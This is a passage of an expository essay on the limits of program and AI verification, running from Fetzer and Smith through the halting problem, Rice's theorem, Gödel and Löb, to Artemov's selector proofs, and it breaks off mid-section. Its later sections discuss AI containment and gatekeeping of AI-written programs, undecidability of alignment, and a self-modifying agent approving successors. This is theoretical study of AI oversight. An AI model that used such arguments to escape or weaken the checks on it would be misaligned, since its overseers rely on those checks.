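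Fetzer said that completely reliable program verification was "not even a theoretical possibility", and many computer scientists objected. Rapaport's (2012) bibliography *Can Programs Be Verified?* lists more than a dozen published letters and replies, including a letter from ten researchers pointedly titled "Editorial Process Verification". It also quotes the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who held that we can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. But in another passage quoted there, Hoare says that even when the program, its compiler and the hardware design have all been proved correct, our confidence is still limited by "the reliability of the electronics". This nearly concedes Fetzer's point, though Hoare plainly thought the concession much smaller than Fetzer did.

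Smith's point has also gained support among people who work on software safety. In a column that egdaylight quotes on the blog *Dijkstra's Cry*, Nancy Leveson, who had signed the letter from the ten researchers, wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". She added that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. In another post, egdaylight says that we can at best prove things about a mathematical model of the running system, but that this can have great practical value. egdaylight adds that using several different models of the same program can increase our confidence in it.

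These limits also apply to people, since Smith says that human reasoning relies on partial models too and cannot be guaranteed correct. He thinks that giving a person a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should worry us for much the same reasons as giving the decision to a computer. The people who doubted the Thule report did better than the machine because they had other information and enough common sense to see that it mattered. They could not compare the machine's model directly with the world either. Smith observed that the programs of his day had no common sense, but his argument about models does not imply that programs must lack it.

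The gap is also more serious in some subjects than in others. Smith allows that it is relatively unproblematic in mathematics, where the objects of study are themselves abstract structures. A proof that a sorting algorithm works does not omit anything like the moon. Fetzer's gap remains, since a hardware fault could make a proof checker accept a bad proof, but rerunning the checker on another computer makes such an error much less likely to go unnoticed.

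### Reason's regress

Catherine Reason applies a related worry to what a machine can know about itself. Gilbert Caplain argued in *Is Consciousness a Computational Property?* (1995) that no computing machine could be conscious. In *Consciousness is Not a Physically Provable Property* (2016), Reason thinks his argument actually supports the subtler conclusion that no computing machine can be *certain* that it is conscious.

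She describes a machine, M, that has to answer the question "Am I conscious?" Let *E* be 1 if M is having a conscious experience and 0 if it is not. M runs a computation *P* and gets an answer, *X*:

*X* = *P*(*E*)

*X* should be YES only if *E* is 1. But a faulty version of *P* could give YES when *E* is 0, so M needs another computation, *P′*, to check that *P* is accurate. *P′* might be faulty too, so M needs another computation to check it, and so on without end. Using *P* to check itself doesn't help, because *P* might handle this new input incorrectly too. Reason concludes that M can never be certain that *P* is accurate, and so can never be certain of *E*.

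Reason then argues that M can follow this reasoning as well as a person can and will realize that it cannot be certain. But she says people can be certain that they are conscious, so they are not machines of this kind. She extends the argument from computations to all physical processes, and infers that when people consider whether they are conscious, their brains should detectably violate the conservation of energy.

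The regress does not depend on consciousness, so it matters here even if one accepts none of that. If *E* is 1 when M's sorting routine is correct and 0 when it is not, the same steps show that M cannot be certain the routine is correct. M has access to that fact only through some process, and it can check that process only by using another. Glassen raised a similar regress about people whose judgments have physical causes.

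But Reason limits her claim to certainty. She says that M may be accurate, and she excludes proofs that offer less than certainty from her argument. Nearly everything that engineers mean by verification therefore remains possible. Suppose two checkers each accept 1 in 100 faulty programs. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 1 in 10,000. The second checker is useful even though nobody has proved it infallible, and no infinite series of checkers is needed. Independence is a strong assumption, and without it the second checker may add much less, depending on the particular checkers.

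Reason's exception for people doesn't extend to ordinary checking either. She suggests that people know they are conscious by "acquaintance", which is direct and involves no process in between. That may be true of consciousness, but nobody is directly acquainted with the correctness of TimSort. Someone who checks it has to read the code, remember what each part does and follow an argument, and each of these processes can go wrong. Reason notes that the word "physical" is redundant in her argument, because the argument applies to *any* process whose output determines the answer. A nonphysical mind that checked proofs one step at a time would face the same regress.

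### Sutton's verification principle

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, argues that a machine that cannot check what it knows will never know very much. This is nearly the opposite of the view that a machine must understand something before it can check it.

*Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) sets out the verification principle, which holds that an AI system can gain knowledge and keep it accurate only as far as it can check that knowledge without help. Otherwise people have to find and fix its errors, and the system can't grow beyond what they can monitor and understand, a limit Sutton sums up in the slogan "Never program anything bigger than your head".

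Chess illustrates his point. Programmers once tried to give chess programs rules for what kinds of moves to make in each kind of position. As they added rules, the rules interacted in unexpected ways and the programs became unreliable. Programs that searched through possible continuations did better, because the search tested whether a move led to a good position. But Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not search to the end of the game, so it scored positions with a function that people had tuned and it could not assess. A system can therefore verify its knowledge at one level and depend on people at another. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, could by contrast assess and improve its own scoring function.

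Sutton's contrasting example is CYC, a project to enter a vast amount of everyday knowledge into a database by hand. Such a database may contain the sentence "Birds have wings", but the system cannot check whether the sentence is true.

In an essay written the day before, Sutton (2001) explains what a test would involve. A robot might have a visual detector that labels some objects as chairs. This connects the word "chair" to what the robot sees, but people still have to say when the label is wrong. If the robot also has routines for trying to sit and a way to measure whether it has succeeded, it can try to sit on the things it has labeled as chairs and use the results to correct the detector. Similarly, a robot that recognizes doorways should be able to learn from one that it cannot pass through. Sutton stresses that this is much harder than adding a fact to a database. Writing that there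 is a book on the table is easy, but verifying it requires a detailed account of what the robot would see and feel if it picked the book up.

Searle would deny that any of this produces understanding. He imagined himself inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Even if he is right, a robot that tries to sit on a cardboard box will fall, and it can use the fall to correct its detector. Sutton wants AI to "understand its knowledge well enough to verify it itself", and that sort of understanding does not require what Searle says is missing.

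Acting on the world is a better answer to the problem Smith raised. Smith himself describes a factory robot that builds a model of a passing wheel, reaches for it and learns from its sensors whether the model was accurate. Because "the world doesn't care about the model", as he writes, the robot can find errors in its model without a general theory of how models relate to the world. But it still needs a standard of success and a sensor that measures it properly. A robot that learns to recognize things it can sit on, for example, will learn to recognize the wrong things if its designers count any contact with an object as sitting. Some tests are also too dangerous to run. Smith's example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defense program of the 1980s, whose software could be fully tested only in a nuclear war.

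Sutton returned to the subject in a 2026 speech about generative AI. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. He applied an old joke about research papers to ordinary generative models, saying that the good parts are not new and the new parts are not good. These models produce variations, he said, but cannot tell which of their new ideas are good.

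This claim is narrower than the headline. Sutton uses "ordinary" generative AI to mean models that do not evaluate their own output while they are running. The evaluation can come from a person choosing the best of several images, or from a checkmate, a formally valid proof or a successful run of a program. Sutton named AlphaProof, which works on mathematics, and the coding tool Claude Code as systems already capable of true discovery, because they test their results as well as generating them. So his complaint is about how some systems are built, not about what machines can do. A language model that assesses its own answer when someone asks falls in between, and whether this counts as evaluation depends on how accurate its assessments are.

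## The view that no program can judge every program

Programs that test their own results can judge many of them correctly. But work that Turing published in 1936 implies that no program can judge every program correctly, however much time and memory it has. Nobody in this debate disputes the theorem, but people disagree about what follows from it. Some conclude that nobody can verify an advanced AI system, or that no machine can build anything more intelligent than itself.

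### A program that does the opposite

Suppose someone has written a checker that takes the text of any program and always answers correctly whether that program outputs 1, meaning that it prints 1 and stops. If we call the checker `outputs_one`, we can use it to write another program, `contrary`:

```
text = the full text of this program
if outputs_one(text):
    print 0
else:
    print 1
```

The first line is possible because a program can read the file that contains it. A program can even rebuild its own text without a file, much as this English instruction does: Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:" Anyone who follows the instruction prints the same instruction. The logician Stephen Kleene proved that this method works in general.

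If the checker answers yes, `contrary` prints 0, so the answer is wrong. If it answers no, `contrary` prints 1, so that answer is wrong too. We assumed that the checker always answers and is never wrong, but either answer it gives about `contrary` is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works. Even a very intelligent checker, which could recognize the problem, would have no right answer to give. Every checker must either answer wrongly about its own `contrary` program or fail to answer yes or no.

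### From one question to nearly all of them

The halting problem is to decide, for any program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. If we had a program that solved it, we could use it to write `outputs_one`. We would first check whether a given program stops. If it doesn't, it never outputs 1, and if it does, we can run it and see whether it outputs 1. Since `outputs_one` is impossible, no program can solve the halting problem.

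If a program stops, we can establish this by running it and waiting. The difficulty is establishing that a program will never stop, because no amount of waiting can show this. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for positive whole numbers with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* and *n* greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. Fermat's Last Theorem is equivalent to the claim that this program never stops, and mathematicians took over 350 years to prove it.

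Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The property might be "sorts every list correctly" or "never prints a password". The theorem follows from the halting problem in a few steps:

- Consider a program that runs forever and does nothing. Suppose that it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.)
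- Choose some program *Q* that has the property.
- Given any program *p*, write a new program that runs *p* silently and, if *p* stops, goes on to behave exactly like *Q*.
- If *p* stops, the new program behaves like *Q* and has the property. If *p* never stops, the new program does nothing forever and lacks it.

A checker for the property would therefore tell us whether *p* stops, which no program can do for every *p*. The theorem is about behavior, so it doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has more than 100 lines. It also doesn't cover whether a program stops within 1,000 steps, since we can run it that long and see.

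### What remains possible

Turing and Rice proved that no single checker can handle every program, always give an answer and always be right. A checker can do any two of these.

A sound checker can handle every program if it is allowed to answer "don't know". For example, it could run a program for a million steps, answer "yes" if the program has printed 1 and stopped, and otherwise answer "don't know". After this checker simulates a million steps of `contrary`, `contrary` is still running its own copy of the checker, so the answer is "don't know". Because that isn't a "yes", `contrary` prints 1 shortly after the million steps. The checker has missed a program that outputs 1, but its answer is not false.

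We can improve such a checker but never complete it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that any sound set of rules for approving safe programs that takes *n* bits to write down omits some safe program of only about *n* bits. Useful partial checkers still exist. Charlesworth describes a tool coordinated by Microsoft Research that proved some operating-system programs stop, and another that proved some practical programs never stop, including one that controls access to protected memory.

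Another option is to restrict the programs. If a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin, every program in it stops, and we can find out whether one outputs 1 by running it. But no program in that language can check every program in it, because `contrary` could then be written in the language too, and the contradiction would return.

Restricting the language also leaves questions about *every* input open. For example, a program can take an even number greater than 2 and print 1 if the number is the sum of two primes. It always stops, but the claim that it prints 1 for every such number is Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle lists as an open problem. Limiting a program's memory as well makes all such questions decidable in principle, because we could check every state the program can be in. However, 300 bits of memory already allow more states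 than there are atoms in the visible universe.

The remaining option is to prove something about one particular program, as people did for the sorting programs described earlier. A shorter example adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*:

```
s = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    s = s + i
return s
```

Under the specification, the program must return *n*(*n* + 1)/2 for every whole number *n* ≥ 0. When *n* is 4, *s* takes the values 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the final value, 10, equals 4 × 5/2. To prove the result for every *n*, we need a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and remains true after each pass. Here the invariant is that *s* = *i*(*i* + 1)/2 and *i* ≤ *n*.

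- Before the loop, *s* and *i* are both 0, so the invariant holds.
- Suppose it holds and the loop runs again, which requires *i* < *n*. The new value of *i* is *i* + 1, which is at most *n*. The new value of *s* is *i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1), which equals (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2. This is the invariant again, with *i* + 1 in place of *i*.
- The loop ends only when *i* is no longer less than *n*. Since *i* ≤ *n* also holds, *i* must equal *n*, so *s* is *n*(*n* + 1)/2.
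- The loop does end, because *n* − *i* goes down by 1 each time and cannot fall below 0.

In *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)*, Filliâtre uses Why3, a verification tool, to give the same kind of proof for Turing's factorial program. The main loop's invariant is that the variable *u* is the factorial of the variable *r*, and the decreasing quantity is *n* − *r*.

Both programs belong to the class covered by Rice's theorem, and both are easy to judge. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right, though we may not know which. So the theorem doesn't prevent us from proving that a particular checker is sound, even if the program being examined is the checker itself. The million-step checker answers yes only after its simulation of a program prints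 1 and stops, so it is sound if the simulation is accurate. Whether a reasoning system can rely on a proof of its own soundness is a separate problem, which comes from the theorems of Gödel and Löb.

### From "no general method" to "not this system"

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to dangerous AI by reducing that problem to the question of whether a program will cause harm. Pérez-Acle illustrates this kind of reduction with a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One program has to solve a puzzle before it opens a safe that must stay closed. If the puzzle has no solution, the program is harmless, so a gatekeeper who could recognize every harmless program of this kind could solve the halting problem.

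If a program opens the safe, the gatekeeper can find out by running it for long enough. Other rules are harder to check. If a program must eventually answer every customer, the gatekeeper can't confirm from any finite record that it complies, because the next customer might wait forever, and generally can't confirm that it has broken the rule either, because a missing answer might still come.

These results are a problem for a gatekeeper that must accept or reject every program it receives. Someone who knows how the gatekeeper works can write a program to defeat it, and a gatekeeper that never approves a dangerous program must reject some harmless ones. But after testing 2.2 million random programs and some self-referential ones, Pérez-Acle found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". Pérez-Acle also says that the paper's theorems do not show that deployed agents fail.

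*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses computational limits on verification to argue that alignment, or making AI systems pursue the right goals, is not a solvable problem. It grants that narrow versions may be solvable under restricted conditions, but correctly says that this does not establish general guarantees. However, the lack of a general guarantee does not show that a particular AI system cannot be verified.

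The paper also cites work showing that even simple properties of a common kind of neural network are NP-complete to verify. A fast method that worked for every such network would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none so far. This result, too, is about the hardest cases, and a designer who can choose which network to build can try to avoid them.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, take this route. They agree that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but propose combining parts already proved to be aligned into systems that always halt. One objection is that requiring systems to halt doesn't make them all verifiable. We may be able to check a system on one finite computer by going through all the cases, but no general method can check such systems on finite computers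 of every size. The Goldbach program lends some support to this objection, since it always stops and still nobody can certify it for every input. But the summing loop also has infinitely many inputs, and a proof of a few lines covers them all. The objection shows that no general method can verify *every* system that halts, but a designer doesn't need one.

For some rules by which programs rewrite themselves, no program can tell for every starting program whether the rewrite preserves a given property. But a system that never stops changing can still have a lasting guarantee if we can prove that its particular rule of change preserves the property. For example, suppose a program prints 2, then rewrites itself to print 4, then 6, and so on forever. We can easily prove that every version prints an even number, because adding 2 to an even number gives another one.

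The same gap appears in the claim that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises and would therefore be equally impossible to verify. A supervisor would have to be very general to predict everything an arbitrary system might do, but not to check proofs about the system and reject any change that comes without one.

### Ewert's halting detectors

In *Programmer*, an excerpt from a chapter in a 2023 book, the programmer Winston Ewert argues from the halting problem that AI will never match human cognitive ability. He thinks human problem-solving, though not consciousness, may well be a very sophisticated algorithm, and he does not claim that people can do what no algorithm can.

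Ewert notes that we can restate many questions, such as whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, as questions about whether some program stops. People can answer some of these questions but not others, so he calls people partial halting detectors. On his view, building an AI means building another partial halting detector, and the builder has to make sure it is accurate. The builder could write a program to search for the AI's mistakes, but whether that search ever stops is another halting question, which the builder, also a partial halting detector, has to answer.

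In the podcast interview *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits* (ID the Future, 2026), Ewert says that a detector can verify only weaker detectors. If it could verify itself or a stronger one, he argues, the contradiction in the standard halting proof would arise. He infers that "an algorithm could only construct an algorithm less sophisticated than itself". This would rule out the "singularity", a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more intelligent successors. Ewert also concludes that evolution could not have produced the human mind, and that the mind must ultimately come from an intelligence that is not an algorithm.

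The standard proof doesn't support the step about vouching. It shows that a sound detector cannot answer one question, about the `contrary` program built from it. Whether the detector ever makes a mistake is a separate question about a different program, and showing that a reasoning system cannot settle it requires something like Gödel's theorem.

Even if Ewert is right about vouching, he still needs the premise that a builder must be able to vouch for what it builds. He defends this in the interview by asking how one could know that an addition to an intelligence is correct without already being that intelligent.

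The halting proof supplies a counterexample. For any detector *D* that never gives a wrong answer, we can write a program that stops if *D* outputs "runs forever" for that same program, and otherwise runs forever. *D* cannot output "runs forever", because the program would then stop, and it cannot output "stops", because the program would then run forever. So *D* gives no answer, and the program runs forever. We can now build a new detector that outputs "runs forever" for this program and uses *D* for everything else. The new detector is never wrong, and it gives an answer for one more program than *D* does.

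A short program can make this improvement to any detector without working through the proof or checking that *D* is sound. The addition is correct as long as *D* is sound. Ewert himself says one can always expand a halting detector to cover more cases.

He could reply that *D* and the improving program together already had the new ability in a latent form. In a sense they did, since they could eventually produce every later version and give its answers. But if latent ability counts, the first system is already as intelligent as anything it will ever build, and the argument sets no limit on how intelligent that first system can be. Adding one contrived answer at a time is not a way to reach a singularity, but it does show that the halting problem doesn't rule one out.

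Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* (2025) reports that Ewert considers recent progress in language models consistent with his prediction that AI will keep improving without surpassing people. This progress is weak evidence for his prediction, because AI would also have to improve before it could surpass people.

### Agents that make mistakes

Charlesworth raises a more general difficulty with applying the theorems of Gödel and Turing to intelligent agents. The halting theorem limits a machine that is assumed to be infallible, and intelligent agents need not be infallible. For example, the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879 that was widely accepted until Percy Heawood pointed out the flaw eleven years later. Turing made a similar point about machines in a 1947 lecture, saying that "if a machine is expected to be infallible,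 it cannot also be intelligent".

A builder that makes mistakes can produce something better than itself without first proving that the result is better. It can try several designs and keep the one that does best on problems with known answers. It may sometimes choose badly, but Turing's theorem doesn't determine how often.

A checker that is allowed to make mistakes still cannot judge the `contrary` program correctly. Charlesworth proves a version of the result that doesn't assume that even 1% of a program's decisions about halting are correct. For any program *S* that makes such decisions, one can mechanically build another program, *S′*, for which *S* gives either a wrong answer or no answer. If *S* gives no answer, *S′* runs forever. The result guarantees one failure but doesn't establish whether there are others, so the error rate of a fallible checker has to be measured.

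Charlesworth uses this to prove his Comprehensibility Theorem, which comes close to the conclusion Ewert wants. Let *A* be any agent, human or artificial, and let *S* be software meant to decide whether programs halt. Suppose *A* can prove, for each program, whether *S* makes a mistake about it, and can also work out any answer that *S* gives. Then *A* can prove that *S* lacks *A*'s ability to solve halting problems, because once *A* has established what *S* does with *S′*, *A* can work out the right answer for *S′*, which *S* cannot give.

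Unlike Ewert's claim, the theorem applies only to software that *A* understands this thoroughly. *A* may still build more capable software whose answers it cannot fully check. The theorem also doesn't account for speed, so *S* could be far more useful than *A* in practice even where the theorem applies. Charlesworth says the theorem is not an argument against human-level AI.

The halting problem does limit self-knowledge. Suppose that *S* has exactly *A*'s ability to solve halting problems, perhaps because it accurately simulates *A*. If *A* could prove, for every program, what *S* will decide about halting and whether that decision is mistaken, *A* could also prove that *S* lacks an ability that *S* has, which is impossible. So no agent can prove all of this about its own halting decisions. This applies to people as well as machines, but neither needs to know all of this to check one answer.

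## Whether a reasoning system can vouch for itself

People who reason with a formal system treat what it proves as true, so it would be reassuring if the system could prove its own reflection principle, the statement that everything it proves is true. Theorems by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb show that a consistent system of ordinary strength cannot prove this, or even the much weaker statement that it never proves a contradiction. This limit on what a system can prove about itself differs from the halting problem, which concerns what a program can decide about programs in general.

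### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, a formal system for the whole numbers. Its axioms cover addition and multiplication and allow proof by induction: if 0 has a property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it. PA can prove things about proofs because we can give every formula and every list of formulas a code number. Checking a proof is mechanical, so "*x* is the code of a proof of *P*" can be written as a statement about numbers.

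For a formal system *T*, let □*P* be the arithmetical statement that some number is the code of a *T*-proof of *P*. The statement that *T* is consistent, Con(*T*), is then "not □(0 = 1)". According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, *T* does not prove Con(*T*) if it meets three conditions:

- A program can tell which formulas are axioms of *T*.
- *T* contains enough arithmetic, including some induction.
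- *T* is consistent.

Gödel outlined the theorem in 1931. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, proved it in Lean for systems that allow induction for at least a limited class of formulas, so the theorem applies even to systems with fairly little arithmetic.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, covers more than consistency. If *T* proves □*P* → *P* (if *P* is provable, then *P*), then *T* already proves *P*. The proof uses three facts about □:

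1. If *T* proves *P*, then *T* proves □*P*.
2. *T* proves that if □(*P* → *Q*) and □*P*, then □*Q*.
3. *T* proves that if □*P*, then □□*P*.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which we can construct in much the same way as a program that contains its own text. Let *S* be a sentence that *T* proves equivalent to □*S* → *P*, or roughly "if this sentence is provable, then *P*". Suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

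- If *S* is provable, then so is its equivalent, □*S* → *P*. By the third fact, □*S* is provable too, and therefore so is *P*. *T* can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □*S* → □*P*.
- *T* also proves □*P* → *P*, by our supposition, so it proves □*S* → *P*.
- That is equivalent to *S*, so *T* proves *S*, and by the first fact it proves □*S*.
- From □*S* and □*S* → *P*, *T* proves *P*.

Gödel's theorem follows if we choose 0 = 1 as *P*. Since *T* proves that 0 = 1 is false, the formula □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "not □(0 = 1)", which is Con(*T*). If *T* proved Con(*T*), by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

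The reflection principle consists of □*P* → *P* for every *P*, and Löb's theorem shows that *T* proves □*P* → *P* only when it already proves *P*. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true" only if it can prove the conjecture itself, even though the statement sounds harmless.

The restriction does not apply to a particular proof. Given any specific text, PA can prove that *if this text is a PA-proof of Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true*. Either the text is not such a proof, which PA can confirm by calculation, or it is, and then PA proves the conjecture. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls this explicit reflection and reports that Gödel noticed it in 1938. So these theorems don't prevent a proof checker from checking a proof, or a system from using a result it has proved, but the system still cannot prove,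 in a single statement, that all its proofs reach true conclusions.

We can add a system's consistency as a new axiom, but this produces a different system. Peano arithmetic (PA) together with Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, proves that PA is consistent, but if the combined system is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the combined system's consistency statement as another axiom produces a third system with the same limitation. Turing studied such sequences of ever stronger systems in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Each system in a sequence can prove the consistency of the earlier ones.

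### What a proof of consistency would be worth

If a system *T* proved its own consistency, the proof would not reassure anyone who doubted *T*, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including Con(*T*). If it proves both *A* and "not *A*", then for any *B* it proves "*A* or *B*" from *A*, and then *B* from "*A* or *B*" and "not *A*". For systems with enough arithmetic and recognizable axioms, Gödel's theorem implies that a proof of Con(*T*) within *T* would show that *T* is inconsistent.

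A consistent system can also prove the false statement that it is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it doesn't prove Con(PA), so adding "PA is inconsistent" as an axiom produces a consistent system that proves that it is inconsistent.

Someone who doubts a system therefore needs evidence from elsewhere. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. It can also be proved in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. These proofs help only people who trust the additional principles. Mathematicians have also used arithmetic intensively for a long time without finding a contradiction, which is empirical evidence that it is consistent.

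### Lucas and Penrose on human insight

J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that people can do something that Gödel's theorem shows a machine cannot. Suppose someone claims that a machine reproduces all of a person's mathematical reasoning. The machine follows fixed rules, so it proves exactly what some formal system *T* proves. If *T* is consistent, Con(*T*) is true but the machine cannot prove it. Lucas says the person can see that it is true, so the machine does not reproduce all of the person's mathematical reasoning. Penrose defended a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

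The argument's weak point is its claim that the person can see that Con(*T*) is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* *T* is consistent, then *T* cannot prove Con(*T*), and *T* can itself prove this conditional statement. The person must also know that *T* is consistent. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge for PA, but the argument needs it for a system that captures everything the person would ever accept as proved. Nobody has written such a system down, and it might be too complicated for anyone to judge whether it is consistent.

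The system might also be inconsistent, because people are not known to be consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he considered basic laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that the laws led to a contradiction. Lucas answered this objection by arguing that people correct contradictions when they find them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But a machine can also be built to stop and revise its axioms when it finds a contradiction. Neither the person nor the machine can be sure of having found every contradiction.

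Penrose later stated his conclusion more carefully in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), arguing that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound algorithm to decide what is true. Even if he is right, they may still use an algorithm that is sound but that they cannot know to be sound, or one that is slightly unsound. In either case people, like the machine, would rely on reasoning they cannot fully certify.

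### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem causes a practical difficulty for a program that rewrites itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Consider an agent that acts only when it has proved, in a system *T*, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. The natural argument for doing so is short:

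1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in *T* that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The second step is an instance of *T*'s reflection principle. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this instance only for actions it can already prove safe. It could check all the successor's possible actions in advance, but then it would gain little by building a faster successor. So, at least by this argument, an agent that insists on proof cannot approve a successor exactly as careful as itself.

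An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system if the agent's own system includes the reflection principle for the weaker one, which states that whatever the weaker system proves is true. The successor can then approve only something weaker still, so if we begin with a system built by adding reflection ten times, no further approvals are possible after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this loss in some formal models. They considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved, and left open what rule a self-modifying agent should use when it reasons with probabilities.

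The obstacle applies to approving a successor's *future* proofs. If the successor has to submit each proof before it acts, the original agent can check that proof and rely on it without any general principle. This takes time and keeps the old agent in charge, which people who worry about self-modifying programs may consider an advantage. The obstacle also doesn't prevent anyone from building a good successor on weaker evidence than proof.

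Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues developed one account of such evidence in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Each probability can be treated as the price of a bet, so at 70% a bet costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount. If it kept underpricing provable statements that follow a simple pattern, a strategy could keep profiting by buying them, so their prices have to rise.

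The group proved that such an algorithm comes to trust its own reasoning in two ways. As *n* grows, its probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than *n* symbols approaches 1, and this remains true if we replace *n* with any faster-growing length that a program can compute. It also learns to defer to its later probabilities. Its probability for a statement, assuming that it will later consider the statement at least 90% likely, is roughly 90% or more. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out because the algorithm never becomes certain. Its probability for Con(PA) stays below 1 even in the limit.

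These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is much too slow to use. But it shows that a reasoner can have well-founded confidence in itself without a proof.

### Systems that give something up

Gödel's theorem has conditions, and a system that fails to meet one of them may be able to prove its own consistency. The computer scientist Dan Willard spent decades looking for such systems. His *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) reviews 25 years of results and emphasizes that his systems can prove their own consistency and still retain much of what Peano arithmetic (PA) implies about numbers. This includes PA's theorems that every number has some property, where a program can check the property for any given number.

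Willard's systems give up the ability to prove that any two numbers have a product, which PA can prove. They can still use subtraction and division, and so confirm that 6 divided by 2 is 3. The loss matters because Gödel's argument needs the codes of proofs about proofs, which are much larger than the codes of the proofs themselves. Squaring a number roughly doubles its length, so starting from 2 and squaring ten times gives a number with 309 digits, whereas adding a number to itself makes it at most one digit longer. If a system can't prove that products always exist, it may be unable to prove that the codes it needs exist.

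How much arithmetic a system must give up to prove its own consistency depends on its rules of proof. A system that uses a restricted method of proof called semantic tableaux can keep addition, but one that uses the usual rules cannot even prove that every number has a next one.

Willard's systems prove their own consistency trivially, because it is one of their axioms. The axiom refers to the whole list of axioms, including itself, and states that no contradiction follows from them. In PA such an axiom would cause a contradiction. Willard had to prove from outside his weaker systems that it causes none there, so anyone who doubts their consistency would need to check that proof. A version of Löb's theorem still applies to these systems despite their weakness, and even systems without addition cannot prove a general reflection principle for statements about all numbers.

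The computer scientist Bryan Ford gives up part of classical logic instead. His *Computable Quantification in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system, RGA, in which a statement is true only if a computation establishes it. A claim about all numbers is true if RGA's own proof search finds a general proof of it, and false if the search refutes it for a particular number. Some claims are neither, including some that RGA proves for each number separately. Classical logic requires each of these claims to be true or false.

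Alfred Tarski proved that a classical system cannot contain a formula that defines truth for all of the system's own sentences. In *Internalized Truth in Reflective Grounded Arithmetic*, Ford (2026) constructs such a formula for reflective grounded arithmetic (RGA), along with a working proof checker for RGA written in RGA's own language. Whenever RGA proves a formula, it also proves that the formula is true, and RGA's consistency follows. Ford verified these results in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that uses classical logic, so the assurance does not come from RGA alone.

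In another paper, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems in Grounded Arithmetic* (2026), Ford aims to prove a single sentence that states consistency for all derivations together. Artemov (2026) explains in *Provability of Consistency* that Ford derives this sentence by adding a new rule of inference, which makes the system strictly stronger.

### Artemov's selector

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, keeps both Peano arithmetic (PA) and classical logic. He accepts Gödel's theorem, but has argued since 2019 that PA proves its own consistency and that logicians have misunderstood what the theorem rules out.

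Artemov's argument goes back to David Hilbert, who hoped to show by elementary means that mathematics is free of contradictions. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) says that Hilbert wanted an operation that takes any derivation and shows that it contains no contradiction, together with a proof that the operation always works. On this view, consistency is a series of statements, one for each derivation. If *C*(*n*) means "*n* is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1", the series is *C*(0), *C*(1), *C*(2) and so on. Con(PA) replaces the series with the single sentence "for every *x*, *C*(*x*)".

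Artemov calls the operation a selector. A selector proof consists of a program *s* that produces a proof of *C*(*n*) when given *n*, and a proof inside PA that

for every *x*, *s*(*x*) is a PA-proof of *C*(*x*).

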